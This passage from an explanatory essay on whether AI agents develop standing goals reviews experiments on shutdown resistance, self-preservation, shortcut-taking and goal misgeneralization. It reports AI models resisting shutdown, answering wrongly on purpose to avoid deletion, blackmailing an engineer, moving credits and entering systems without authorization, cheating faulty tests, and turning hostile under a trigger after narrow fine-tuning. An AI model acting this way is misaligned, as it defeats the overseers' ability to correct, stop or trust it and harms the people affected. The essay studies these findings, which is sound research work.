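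The theorems assume that the agent acts optimally for its rewards, and they count every arrangement of rewards equally, however unlikely training would be to produce it. They don't assume that R stays the same across tasks. If each task came with a new R, the theorems would apply to each task separately and wouldn't imply any similarity between one task's R and the next. Turner and colleagues also conjectured that far-sighted agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

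Thorstad distinguishes between pursuing some power and pursuing enough to disempower humanity. The case for existential risk requires that a wide range of agents do the second, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and he thinks the theorems fall well short of showing that they would. An agent might keep its options open so that it can save the whales, for example. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

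Thorstad has two more objections to the counting. In the first, designers replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, that an agent can move around in but never leave. If the number of options determines what most agents choose, most would go there, and the danger would be easy to remove. But a clever agent might see that the sheep are all much alike, in which case counting states is a poor guide to what it would do. In the second, Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way.

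These are strong objections to treating the proportion of reward functions as a forecast, but they don't affect the shutdown calculation, which starts with one particular goal. The assistant has a reason to stay on because the website isn't finished. It has no reason to choose Dreamland, because counting sheep wouldn't finish the website.

But disabling one switch falls far short of disempowering humanity, and here Thorstad's distinction does apply. A task goal would lead to that outcome only if the task were very large and the system gave very little weight to everything else. Thorstad quotes Stuart Russell's example of a superintelligent system that is asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible and, within weeks, has given tumors to every living person to test its drugs. The system could do this without a standing goal if it disregarded the harm involved in completing its task. When Thorstad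 proposed the plan to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, it refused, saying that its aim would be to save lives without causing needless harm. This is good evidence that the model understood what a person asking for a cure would want, but much weaker evidence about what a model would do partway through a long task that it could finish only by breaking a rule.

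## How often AI agents with task goals resist shutdown or take resources

Several recent experiments give models a task that they can finish only, or more easily, by breaking a rule. The most extensive is a benchmark from May 2026, *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko). It gave ten language models seven workplace tasks and checked for shortcuts such as taking another team's money or switching off a shutdown control.

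An agent might resist shutdown or take resources for different reasons. As in the off-switch example, a task goal gives it a reason to resist only until the task is done, whereas a standing goal could make it resist even when shutdown wouldn't interfere with the task. The agent might also act out of habit, perhaps learned from stories in which machines plead for their lives. A habit should depend on familiar cues and may appear where it serves no goal. Comparing the agent's behavior in two nearly identical situations can sometimes distinguish these explanations in a way that a single overall rate can't.

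### An official route and a shortcut

Each task takes place in a small simulated workplace with policies, logs and command-line tools. In one, a team's cloud services will slow down unless the agent deals with a budget shortfall. The agent is supposed to scale the services back, request an extension and record the decision, but it can instead move credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In other tasks, the agent can override a maintenance freeze to finish a software release, or tamper with the schedule for shutting down the machine it is working on.

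The prompt never mentions the shortcut, so the agent has to find it. A program then checks the state of the files and services, so the agent's explanation doesn't affect the score.

Every task comes in eight variants, most of which change one thing. Each model ran each variant of each task three times, for 210 runs per variant and 1,680 in all.

| Variant | Situation | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
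| A | Rules forbid the shortcut, and the official route works | 4 |
| B | As A, but someone is watching | 6 |
| C | As A, but the rules are vague | 14 |
| D | As A, but success is critical | 4 |
| E | As D, with existential framing added | 3 |
| F | As A, but the rules permit the shortcut | 17 |
| G | As F, but the shortcut doesn't help with the task | 1 |
| H | As A, but the official route is blocked | 37 |

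Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues give the counts for A and H, and the other counts can be calculated from the differences they report. The total is 86 runs, or 5.1%. The rules allowed the shortcut in 18 of those runs, so the rate of rule-breaking is below 5.1%.

### When agents took the shortcut

Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, far more than any other change. In one blocked run of the budget task, GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was still 500 credits short after scaling back the services. It took the credits from another team and wrote that finance would sort it out afterwards. GPT-5.5 reached the same point, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Agents avoided the shortcut, as GPT-5.5 did, in 173 of the 210 blocked runs, although avoiding it nearly always meant failing the task.

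Telling agents that success was critical made no difference in variant D. This is only weak evidence against a task goal, which should make an agent more willing to break a rule only if doing so helps it finish the task. The official route was open in this variant, and agents finished 98.9% of their tasks when it was open, so they had little to gain from the shortcut. A fairer test would combine critical stakes with a blocked route, but the benchmark has no such variant.

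The comparison between F and G is better evidence about goals. The rules permit the shortcut in both, but agents took it 17 times in F, where it helped with the task, and once in G, where it didn't. An agent that wanted resources for their own sake, or took them out of habit, would have had as much reason to take them in G. A model-assisted review of the run records also suggests that agents took the shortcut to complete the task. It found a task-directed shortcut in 83 of the 86 cases, and in 74 of those the agent had tried the official route first.

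Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 66.3% of the cases, and three of the seven tasks produced 84.9%. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 produced none. All ten models had the same task goals and the same opportunities, so the difference probably lies in how much weight each gives to a rule. A follow-up with the two Gemini models supports this. When the official route was blocked on the three tasks with the most cases, they took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A general reminder to report obstacles instead of breaking policy cut that to 4. Gemini 3.1 Pro's count fell from 7 of 9 runs to none, although the shortcut was as useful as before.

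Each of these runs ends after one task, so the benchmark can't show whether an agent would keep what it took for the next one. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) came closer to testing this by giving agents ten system-administration jobs in a row within one conversation. It looked for agents that took more than a job required. For example, an agent asked to tighten the settings for remote login might also add its own key so it could get back in later. Across seven models and 2,800 tasks, the corrected estimates of such behavior ranged from 0 to about 5% per model. The judges detected power-seeking every time when prompts explicitly encouraged it, so the low rates probably aren't due to the judges missing it.

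Even a higher rate would have been hard to interpret, because the agents could see the names of upcoming jobs and might have saved a key to use in them. Azarm and colleagues did find more resistance to goal changes than power-seeking. The resistance could indicate a standing goal, but an agent partway through a job might also resist a change in order to finish that job.

Some of the evidence comes from accidents. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic found that they had pursued the exercise recklessly and had tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt to conceal anything and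 no goal beyond the exercise. These findings fit a task goal with too little restraint, and the incidents show that pursuing such a goal can do real damage. Habit may also have contributed, as Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, which may have biased its models towards assuming they are in one.

### A shutdown notice during a math quiz

The best-known experiment on shutdown comes from Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, who published a journal version in 2026. Thorstad (2026) describes the method in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Thirteen models solved a list of math problems, running a command to fetch each one. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would start a script that shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok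 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

That version had no instruction to accept the shutdown. When Schlatter and colleagues added one, resistance fell to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when they specified that the shutdown should happen even if it interrupted the task. Its rate dropped to 2% only when they gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

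In July 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied to an earlier report of the experiment. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues that the models had two conflicting instructions and no clear way to rank them. In a similar quiz, Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed the shutdown notice immediately in 7% of 1,000 runs. Telling it in advance to comply raised this to 84%. A prompt that ranked the shutdown above everything else and explained how to carry it out raised it to 100%. It stayed at 100% when the prompt added that a newer model would replace Gemini and that Gemini's own copy would be wiped. The same prompts removed the resistance in o3 and a smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini.

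The low starting figure isn't directly comparable with Palisade's results, because this count was stricter. A model failed the test if it listed the files in its folder before complying.

In a control, the shutdown notice arrived after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models complied every time. This is the most useful result for the question of standing goals, because a model that valued staying on for its own sake would have had the same reason to resist after the quiz as during it. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the models might have a mild preference for survival that obedience outweighs, and the control doesn't rule this out.

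Readers of the post disagreed about what the results with clearer instructions showed. One objected that the model may still have worked out that being shut down would stop it from finishing the task, but given the new instruction more weight. This seems right, because ambiguity in the original instructions explains why the model put the task first, but its reason to resist shutdown still had to come from the task.

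Another participant worried much more about standing goals than about goals that a model takes from its prompt. The objector replied that the difference hardly matters for the risk, since convergent subgoals can arise again in every session. The answer was that people who can set the goal in each session can also set limits in plain language. Grok 4's results show that this can work, but that the first two wordings of the limit may fail.

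Thorstad gives other reasons for caution. The experiment used a single task with little at stake, and after the first clarification nearly all the resistance came from one of the thirteen models. Gemini's reasoning also suggests that it often treated the quiz as a puzzle. In the original version, a third of the runs where it failed to comply included reasoning about whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. A model that disables a script to solve a supposed puzzle is still pursuing a task goal, though not the one its instructions described.

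### Stop requests in ordinary work

Shutdown tests built from ordinary work are harder to mistake for puzzles. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) cut short recordings of agents doing programming work and inserted a request to stop. They used 50 recordings from each of three collections, one made up of real developers' sessions. They tested seven models with six different requests at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check a signature to confirm that a request came from the authorized operator.

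Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one collection of benchmark tasks, 3.6% on the other, and 1.4% on the developers' sessions. Qwen 3.8 27B, a small open-weight model, had the highest rate of any model, at 11.7%.

In every collection, models carried on least often after a message saying that the team had canceled the task and wouldn't use the agent's changes. On the developers' sessions, they carried on after 0.3% of these messages, compared with 2.7% of plain requests to stop. The cancellation message didn't tell the agent to stop, but it removed the reason to continue. That should matter much more to an agent with only a task goal than to one that wants to keep running. The difference between the two rates is small, though, and an order from a human overseer stopped models almost as reliably as the cancellation message.

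Some apparent resistance is doubt about who is asking. In an earlier version of one benchmark, which had no signature check, Qwen's rate of apparent resistance was 47.5%, and the rate for Anthropic's Fable 5 was 23.0%, compared with zero when the check was included. But doubt can't explain every case, because 60.8% of the failures in the developers' sessions came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, confirmed one request and then postponed stopping because its fix was finished but not yet submitted.

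Biyani and colleagues point out that they tested only goals supplied in the prompt. To test whether a model also resists for the sake of a goal it learned in training, researchers could train a goal into it, then send the same requests during tasks unrelated to that goal.

### When the agent's own fate changes

The strongest evidence against a purely task-based explanation comes from the benchmark *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, November 2026), in which a simulated person gives an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down, give up access or report its own mistake. Across fifteen models, agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 runs. The definition is broad enough to include an agent that protests and then complies, and one that hands the decision back to the person, as Claude Haiku 5.5 often did.

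Some scenarios come in pairs that keep the decision the same but change who it harms. In one pair, an agent takes a short knowledge test. It answered wrongly on purpose in 5% of runs when the score had no consequences, and in 24% when a high score would lead to its replacement and deletion. The goal of doing well on the test can't explain the difference, since correct answers serve that goal in both versions.

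Other paired comparisons suggest that agents resist to protect their work. A coding agent asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of runs, but in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Agents also resisted a cost cut at least as often when it would remove an ordinary tool (64%) as when it would remove the agent (51%).

The different reasons that agents gave for resisting also responded to different changes in the scenario. When the scenario threatened restriction instead of permanent deletion, resistance that cited the agent's own fate fell from 10% of runs to 3%, while resistance that cited the task stayed at 12%. When the work was made less likely to fail without the agent, resistance that cited the task fell by roughly half, and resistance that cited the agent's fate did not change. The stated reasons may not be the real ones, but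 it would be odd for them to track the situation this closely if they were entirely made up.

So some models protect themselves for reasons other than the task. They could have a standing goal of survival, or a habit triggered by talk of deletion. Training can produce such a habit fairly easily. For example, *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned to argue for its own continued operation.

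Results for Gemini 3.1 Pro help separate the two, because several of these studies tested it. It had the highest rate in the self-preservation benchmark, at 64%. In the tests built from programming work, it failed to comply with at most 1.1% of signed requests in any collection. It also stopped for 26 of 32 fake shutdown requests that Biyani and colleagues hid in files and other data. It had a good reason to ignore those requests because they were fake, so its stopping suggests that staying on was not its overriding goal.

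The studies define resistance differently, and the threats they test differ in severity, since a stop request ends one job while most of the self-preservation scenarios threaten deletion. But Gemini's rate of resistance in those scenarios barely changed when the threat was restriction instead of deletion, so the size of the threat is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Its resistance looks more like a context-bound motivation or habit that appears in conversations about its own future but not in programming work. Researchers could test this by describing the same deletion in unfamiliar words, or by letting the model learn of it from a log file during unrelated work. The resistance should fade in these tests if it is a habit tied to the usual wording, but persist if it comes from a standing goal.

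### One model at sixteen points in training

If learning to achieve results produces these tendencies, they should grow as a model learns. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested this on sixteen saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model. The first version had learned by imitating example answers, and the second had also trained on people's preferences between answers. The other fourteen came from successive points in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code.

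Each version answered the same 76 written prompts about situations that might lead an AI to deceive people, copy itself or avoid shutdown. Another model judged whether each answer showed such behavior. The share of answers that did was 25.0% for the first version and 38.2% for the second. It peaked at 46.1% early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 11.8% for the final version. For a larger model in the same family, with 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, the share fell from 35.5% for the first version to 22.4% for the last.

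This is evidence against the idea that rewarding results steadily strengthens convergent subgoals, but it is limited because the models only described what they would do and had no tools to do it. Some prompts also encourage bad answers, including a request for any steps "humans may not immediately notice". The final version may have stopped writing about schemes while still being able to think of them. The height of the peak is also uncertain, since a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of answers at that point, compared with 88% at the end.

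Giving the same sixteen versions tools and a blocked budget task would be more informative. If later versions took the shortcut more often but wrote about schemes less, their written answers would be a poor guide to what they do when pursuing a task.

### Whether rates rise with capability

Some results suggest that more capable models resist more. Ethan Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models expressed stronger preferences for keeping their goals, according to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026). In Schlatter's first experiment, the three most capable models resisted most. Alparslan and colleagues compared a larger and a smaller OLMo model at two stages, and the larger one scored higher at both.

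In the newer tests of agents, by contrast, newer or more capable models mostly had lower rates of bad behavior. In the self-preservation benchmark, Zhang and colleagues found one of the highest rates in Claude Haiku 5.5, at 61%, and one of the lowest in the more capable Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4%, against 64% for the older Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the tests with signed stop requests, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol were at or below 0.3% in every collection, well below Qwen's worst result. When Anthropic recreated one of its security incidents in a simulation, two newer models took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for the model from the original incident.

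Rates therefore don't rise steadily with capability. This is evidence against the view that capability alone produces self-preservation, but none of these comparisons isolates capability. Newer models have usually also had different safety training, and Anthropic attributes some of its improvement to that. More capable models may also be better at recognizing a test and behaving well in it. A cleaner comparison would use models of several sizes with the same training and ask them to stop when stopping wouldn't interfere with their tasks. If resistance still grew with size, the task goal couldn't explain it.

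## What training experiments show about skills and motives carrying over

Researchers who train a system themselves can choose what to reward, whereas anyone testing a finished model has to guess what its training rewarded. They can then change the situation and see which parts of the behavior persist. The best-known early experiment of this kind used a simple video game.

### A coin that moved

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a two-dimensional game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a route. But in every training level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall.

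For the test, the researchers put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still cleared the obstacles and avoided the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Its skill carried over to the new levels without the goal its trainers intended.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often. *CoinRun* (2023), a later attempt to fix the problem, trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels. The agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

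Langosco and colleagues wanted to distinguish an agent that pursues the wrong goal from one that is merely lost. They compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), summed over possible reward functions R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d), summed over possible devices d

p_agt is the probability of the path if something pursuing a reward produced it, and p_dev is its probability if it came from a "device", a policy that isn't optimized for anything. The weights η are the prior plausibility of each reward or device. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent earns little reward in the new setting but p_agt is still larger than p_dev on average. In a small grid world, a path that went straight to the square where the goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorized one route and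 moved randomly when it started somewhere else.

### The goal that did transfer

By this measure, the agent that heads for the old square is pursuing a goal, so a goal did carry over. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the CoinRun experiment, says the agent learned to reach the end of the level. Someone who thinks that goals carry over with skills could therefore count CoinRun as support, because the agent kept pursuing the same goal in levels where doing so no longer earned a reward.

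Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to try to find out what the agent was aiming for. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and adding a coin did not discernibly change those values. So the agent's actions fit the goal "move right", the critic's estimates fit "get to the wall", and neither fits "get the coin".

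In another of their games, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102). The training reward had never distinguished color from shape, so something about the network or the learning method must have favored color.

I think the rival reading of CoinRun describes the agent's behavior correctly, but it gives little support to the claim that capable systems need standing goals. The agent only ever had one task, and nothing in training rewarded it for noticing that the target had changed. A little variety in training was enough to change which goal carried over. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin. In the 2022 replication, agents trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the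 level could find coins anywhere.

### Insecure code and hostile answers

A small amount of extra training on one subject can change how a language model behaves on others, even though the model has seen far more variety than the CoinRun agent. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were hostile or harmful, including statements that AI should enslave humanity. The original model gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions they had chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%.

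In one control, the user asked for insecure code to use in a computer security class. The resulting model learned to write the same kind of code but didn't become hostile. So writing bad code isn't enough to cause the spread, which seems to depend on what the code implies about the assistant.

In another version, the assistant wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. This model gave hostile answers on many subjects when the trigger was present and almost none when it was absent, so its bad conduct generalized across subjects but only within one context. A tester who didn't know the trigger would have found almost nothing wrong.

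Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues followed this up in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), producing the effect with other kinds of training data, such as bad medical advice, and in models with only half a billion parameters. Models that small plan very poorly, so the spread is unlikely to depend on skill at planning.

Anthropic saw a similar effect in its real training environments. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes an experiment in which Claude was told not to cheat but worked in environments where cheating was possible. After cheating, it began to behave destructively in other ways too. Amodei thinks the model had concluded that it was a "bad person". He says Anthropic solved the problem by changing the instructions to invite Claude to cheat whenever it could, explaining that this would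 help people understand the environments. As with the security class, the same act had different effects once it no longer implied bad intentions.

Good conduct can also carry over to new situations. OpenAI reported in 2026 that rewarding a model for traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved its results on several alignment benchmarks. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment with open models and their own training data. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, the traits improved even in domains left out of training. The effect was much weaker in the other models they tried. They suspect their data wasn't good enough for those models and newer models had less room to improve.

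### Cheating copied from teammates

A tendency can also carry over between tasks without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An agent that obeyed them could either point out the fault or hand in a proper solution and accept failing that test. Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 94% cheated when they saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in a shared record.

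Vaid then gave agents a second problem with an empty record. In the table, "second problem" means the share that cheated there.

| What the agent had met before | Second problem |
|---|---|
| An accepted cheat, earlier in the same conversation | 70% |
| Only written notes from an agent that had seen an accepted cheat | 39% |
| An empty record on the first problem | 32% |

The tendency carried over well within a conversation but hardly at all when a new agent took over. In a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents, cheating on the first problem rose to 30%, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

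The models' weights stayed fixed, so whatever carried over was in the conversation. It may have been information about the rules rather than a motive. Agents often cited the acceptance of a cheat when they explained why they copied it. Of 68 agents that worked alone and were simply told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that had an empty record and were not told this. Similarly, an employee who sees a colleague's padded expenses approved might pad her own on later trips without caring about money any more than before. This reading would also help explain the results from the networks, where no submission was marked as accepted.

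But knowing that cheating is allowed doesn't fully explain the results, since 59 of 172 agents cheated after a reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat they saw. Some of them may just have been copying a method that worked. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

If the assistant that works on both the servers and the wedding does so in one long conversation, the shortcuts it took on Monday could make it more likely to take shortcuts on Tuesday. Starting a new conversation with a page of notes would remove most of this effect.

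### When good behavior stays narrow

Restraint does not always spread as easily as bad behavior did in Betley's experiment. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes one such failure in Anthropic's Claude 4 models. Nearly all the safety training for those models consisted of ordinary chats without tools. This was enough for chatting, but when the models worked as agents in fictional companies, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Their skills, such as using the company's email, had carried over to the new setting, but much of their restraint had not.

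Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better in one of these scenarios when the AI in it was called Claude than when it had another name. Kutasov and colleagues think that where safety training leaves a gap, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, from text that includes a lot of science fiction about disloyal machines.

They then compared several kinds of extra training by measuring how often Claude Sonnet 4 did something seriously harmful. They averaged this rate over three scenarios that involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

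| Extra training | Size in tokens | Harmful acts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Assistants resisting very similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the assistant discussing its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The second row is surprising because every example showed an assistant doing the right thing in a situation much like the test, yet training on these examples made only a modest difference. The advice data in the last row looks nothing like the test, since the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. It still worked as well as a set of near copies of the test that was 28 times as large.

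Kutasov and colleagues also checked whether the improvement extended beyond the three scenarios. Training on near copies of the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, while training on the advice did better on an audit of this kind. Released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on near copies, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

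The paper concludes that reasons generalize better than examples. I find this plausible but not fully established. The most important step in making the advice data was a final rewrite, in which Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. Leaving out the rewrite raised the rate of harmful acts to 19%. But a rewrite can improve the advice itself as well as the reasons for it, so the comparison doesn't show whether better advice or better reasons lowered the rate.

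People at Anthropic have given different accounts of how well this kind of training generalizes. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that training at the level of character was turning out to be "surprisingly powerful" and to generalize well. That December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be true if the best methods have effects that generalize widely and many others don't, as Kutasov and colleagues found. But Lindsey was writing after Anthropic had been using the better methods for some time, which is a reason not to assume that they succeed.

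### Habits that pay in many tasks

These experiments suggest a way for a motive to become general that doesn't depend on the argument from novel plans. If a way of behaving earns reward in many training tasks, a network might learn it as a default and apply it in new tasks, including ones where it doesn't help. The network could do this without searching for plans or representing what the behavior is useful for.

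A third game from Langosco and colleagues shows this on a very small scale. An agent in a maze earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting, but the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and collecting them took time. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was already carrying. The agent had learned to collect keys as a means of opening chests, and it kept collecting them when it had more than it could use. Langosco and colleagues don't claim that their agents had learned to search for plans.

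Training might produce a habit of acquiring extra access if, for example, doing so added 1 point of reward in 90 of 100 training tasks and subtracted 1 point in the other 10.

- A system that never acquires extra access gains nothing.
- A system that always does so gains 90 − 10 = 80 points.
- A system that does so only when it helps gains 90 points.

Most of the gain comes from the crude habit. The last 10 points require the system to tell the two kinds of task apart, which may be much harder to learn. If no task ever penalized extra access, training would not reward the system for learning the difference. The CoinRun result is encouraging because exceptions in only 2% of the levels helped a great deal, although someone had to know which exception to include.

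Amodei describes the usual argument that AI will inevitably seek power. According to this argument, a model trains on many kinds of task, such as writing an app, proving a theorem and designing a drug. Gaining power helps with all of them, so the model will "generalize the lesson". Amodei says the model could either acquire an inherent tendency to seek power or reason about each task in a way that leads it to seek power for that task. Only the inherent tendency would be a motive that carries over between tasks.

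Amodei answers that this is a vague argument about incentives that people mistake for a proof. It assumes that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal and derives all its methods from that goal. Anthropic's researchers have found that models are much more complicated. They pick up a wide range of humanlike characters, or "personas", from the text they first learn from, and Amodei says that later training is believed mostly to select among these. This training can also teach a model how to do a task, so the model doesn't have to work out its methods from the goal alone.

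This is a reasonable objection to the claim that power-seeking is inevitable, and results from the previous section support it. Agents took forbidden resources almost only when doing so helped with the task, unlike the agent that hoarded keys, and the open model that Alparslan and colleagues followed through reinforcement learning wrote about schemes less often by the end. But a model can carry a persona from one task to the next. Amodei accepts that a model could have a power-hungry persona, perhaps from fiction, without having reasoned that it should seek power. He also expects some unwanted behaviors to be focused and persistent, and models to become more coherent over long periods as they take on longer tasks. So his objection rebuts the claim of inevitability, but a good deal of the risk remains.

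The risk depends partly on what the training tasks have in common. Companies now train models by rewarding results in a large and quickly growing variety of environments, because they want skills that work everywhere. Any habit that earns reward in most of those environments is reinforced just as broadly. Kutasov and colleagues warn that standard safety data may not generalize as well as it used to now that this training has grown so much. They also don't believe their own methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage it.

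## What coherence theorems say about goals

Another argument for standing goals does not depend on which habits training rewards. It starts from the observation that an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose things it values and get nothing in return. Defenders say a very capable agent would avoid such losses, and so would act as if it were maximizing a single quantity. They call the mathematical results behind this claim *coherence theorems*. If the claim is true, it might supply the missing step in the argument from novel plans, because a single ranking of all possible outcomes would cover both servers and weddings.

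### Preferences, utilities and a circular trade

An agent prefers one outcome to another if it would choose the first over the second. A *utility function* gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The *expected utility* of an action is the average utility of its possible results, with likelier results counting for more. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, writes it as

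EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) · U(sₐ), summed over every state s the world might be in,

where Cr(s) is how likely the agent thinks state s is, and U(sₐ) is the utility of what happens if it takes action a in that state.

Suppose the assistant gives a dry garden wedding a utility of 1, a wet one 0, and a wedding in a hall 0.6. If the chance of rain is 30%, the garden's expected utility is 0.7, so the assistant books it. At 50%, the garden's expected utility falls to 0.5, so the assistant books the hall.

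Some preferences don't fit any utility function. Suppose an agent prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, each by more than $1. If it starts with A, it will pay a trader $1 to swap A for B, $1 to swap B for C, and $1 to swap C for A, which leaves it with A again and $3 less. A utility function would have to give B a higher number than A, C a higher number than B, and A a higher number than C, which is impossible.

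People could come to have cyclic preferences innocently. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When she can't taste a difference, she takes the smaller amount. But she can taste the difference between one and three, and prefers three.

An agent that knows about all the offers in advance can escape this simple money pump. It sees that accepting the second swap would lead it to accept the third and end up with A again, so it stops at B after paying $1. Gustafsson therefore designed a version that works against agents with foresight. The trader first asks for $1 to go away. If the agent refuses, the trader offers it C for A, and if it refuses that too, B for A. The agent could keep A for free by refusing everything. But it knows it would accept B at the last step, so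 refusing C at the middle step would leave it with B. It prefers C to B, so it would take C. Refusing to pay at the first step would therefore leave it with C, and it pays because it prefers A minus $1 to C.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed the best-known coherence theorem in the 1940s. It uses four axioms about preferences between gambles, each of which assigns probabilities to outcomes.

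- *Completeness*: for any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it will give up Y for a gamble between X and Z when X is likely enough, but not when Z is likely enough.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble with some chance of X to the same gamble with Y in place of X.

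An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent likes one gamble at least as much as another exactly when the first gamble's expected utility is at least as high.

We can assign utilities in the wedding example by setting the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0. The hall's utility is the chance of a dry day at which the assistant would be indifferent between the hall and the garden, here 0.6. Independence then lets us replace every outcome in a complicated gamble with an equivalent gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The agent prefers whichever complicated gamble gives the best outcome the higher chance after this replacement.

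The theorem doesn't mention trades or losses, and it doesn't restrict what the agent wants. Applying it to AI requires two more claims, set out by Bales, who traces the argument to Omohundro and Yudkowsky. The first is that a trader can lead any agent that violates an axiom into a sure loss. The second is that highly capable AI systems will avoid such losses. Together they imply that these systems will satisfy the axioms and act as if they maximized expected utility.

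The first claim fails for continuity, at least so far. The closest anyone has come to supporting it is an example of an agent that would pay a penny to avoid any chance of some bad outcome, however small. That may be odd, but the agent does get a lower chance of the bad outcome in return. Bales thinks this gap is manageable because one could treat continuity as a simplifying assumption.

### A utility function for any behavior

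In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a more basic problem. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the agent's next action. Then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would in fact do a after h, and 0 otherwise.

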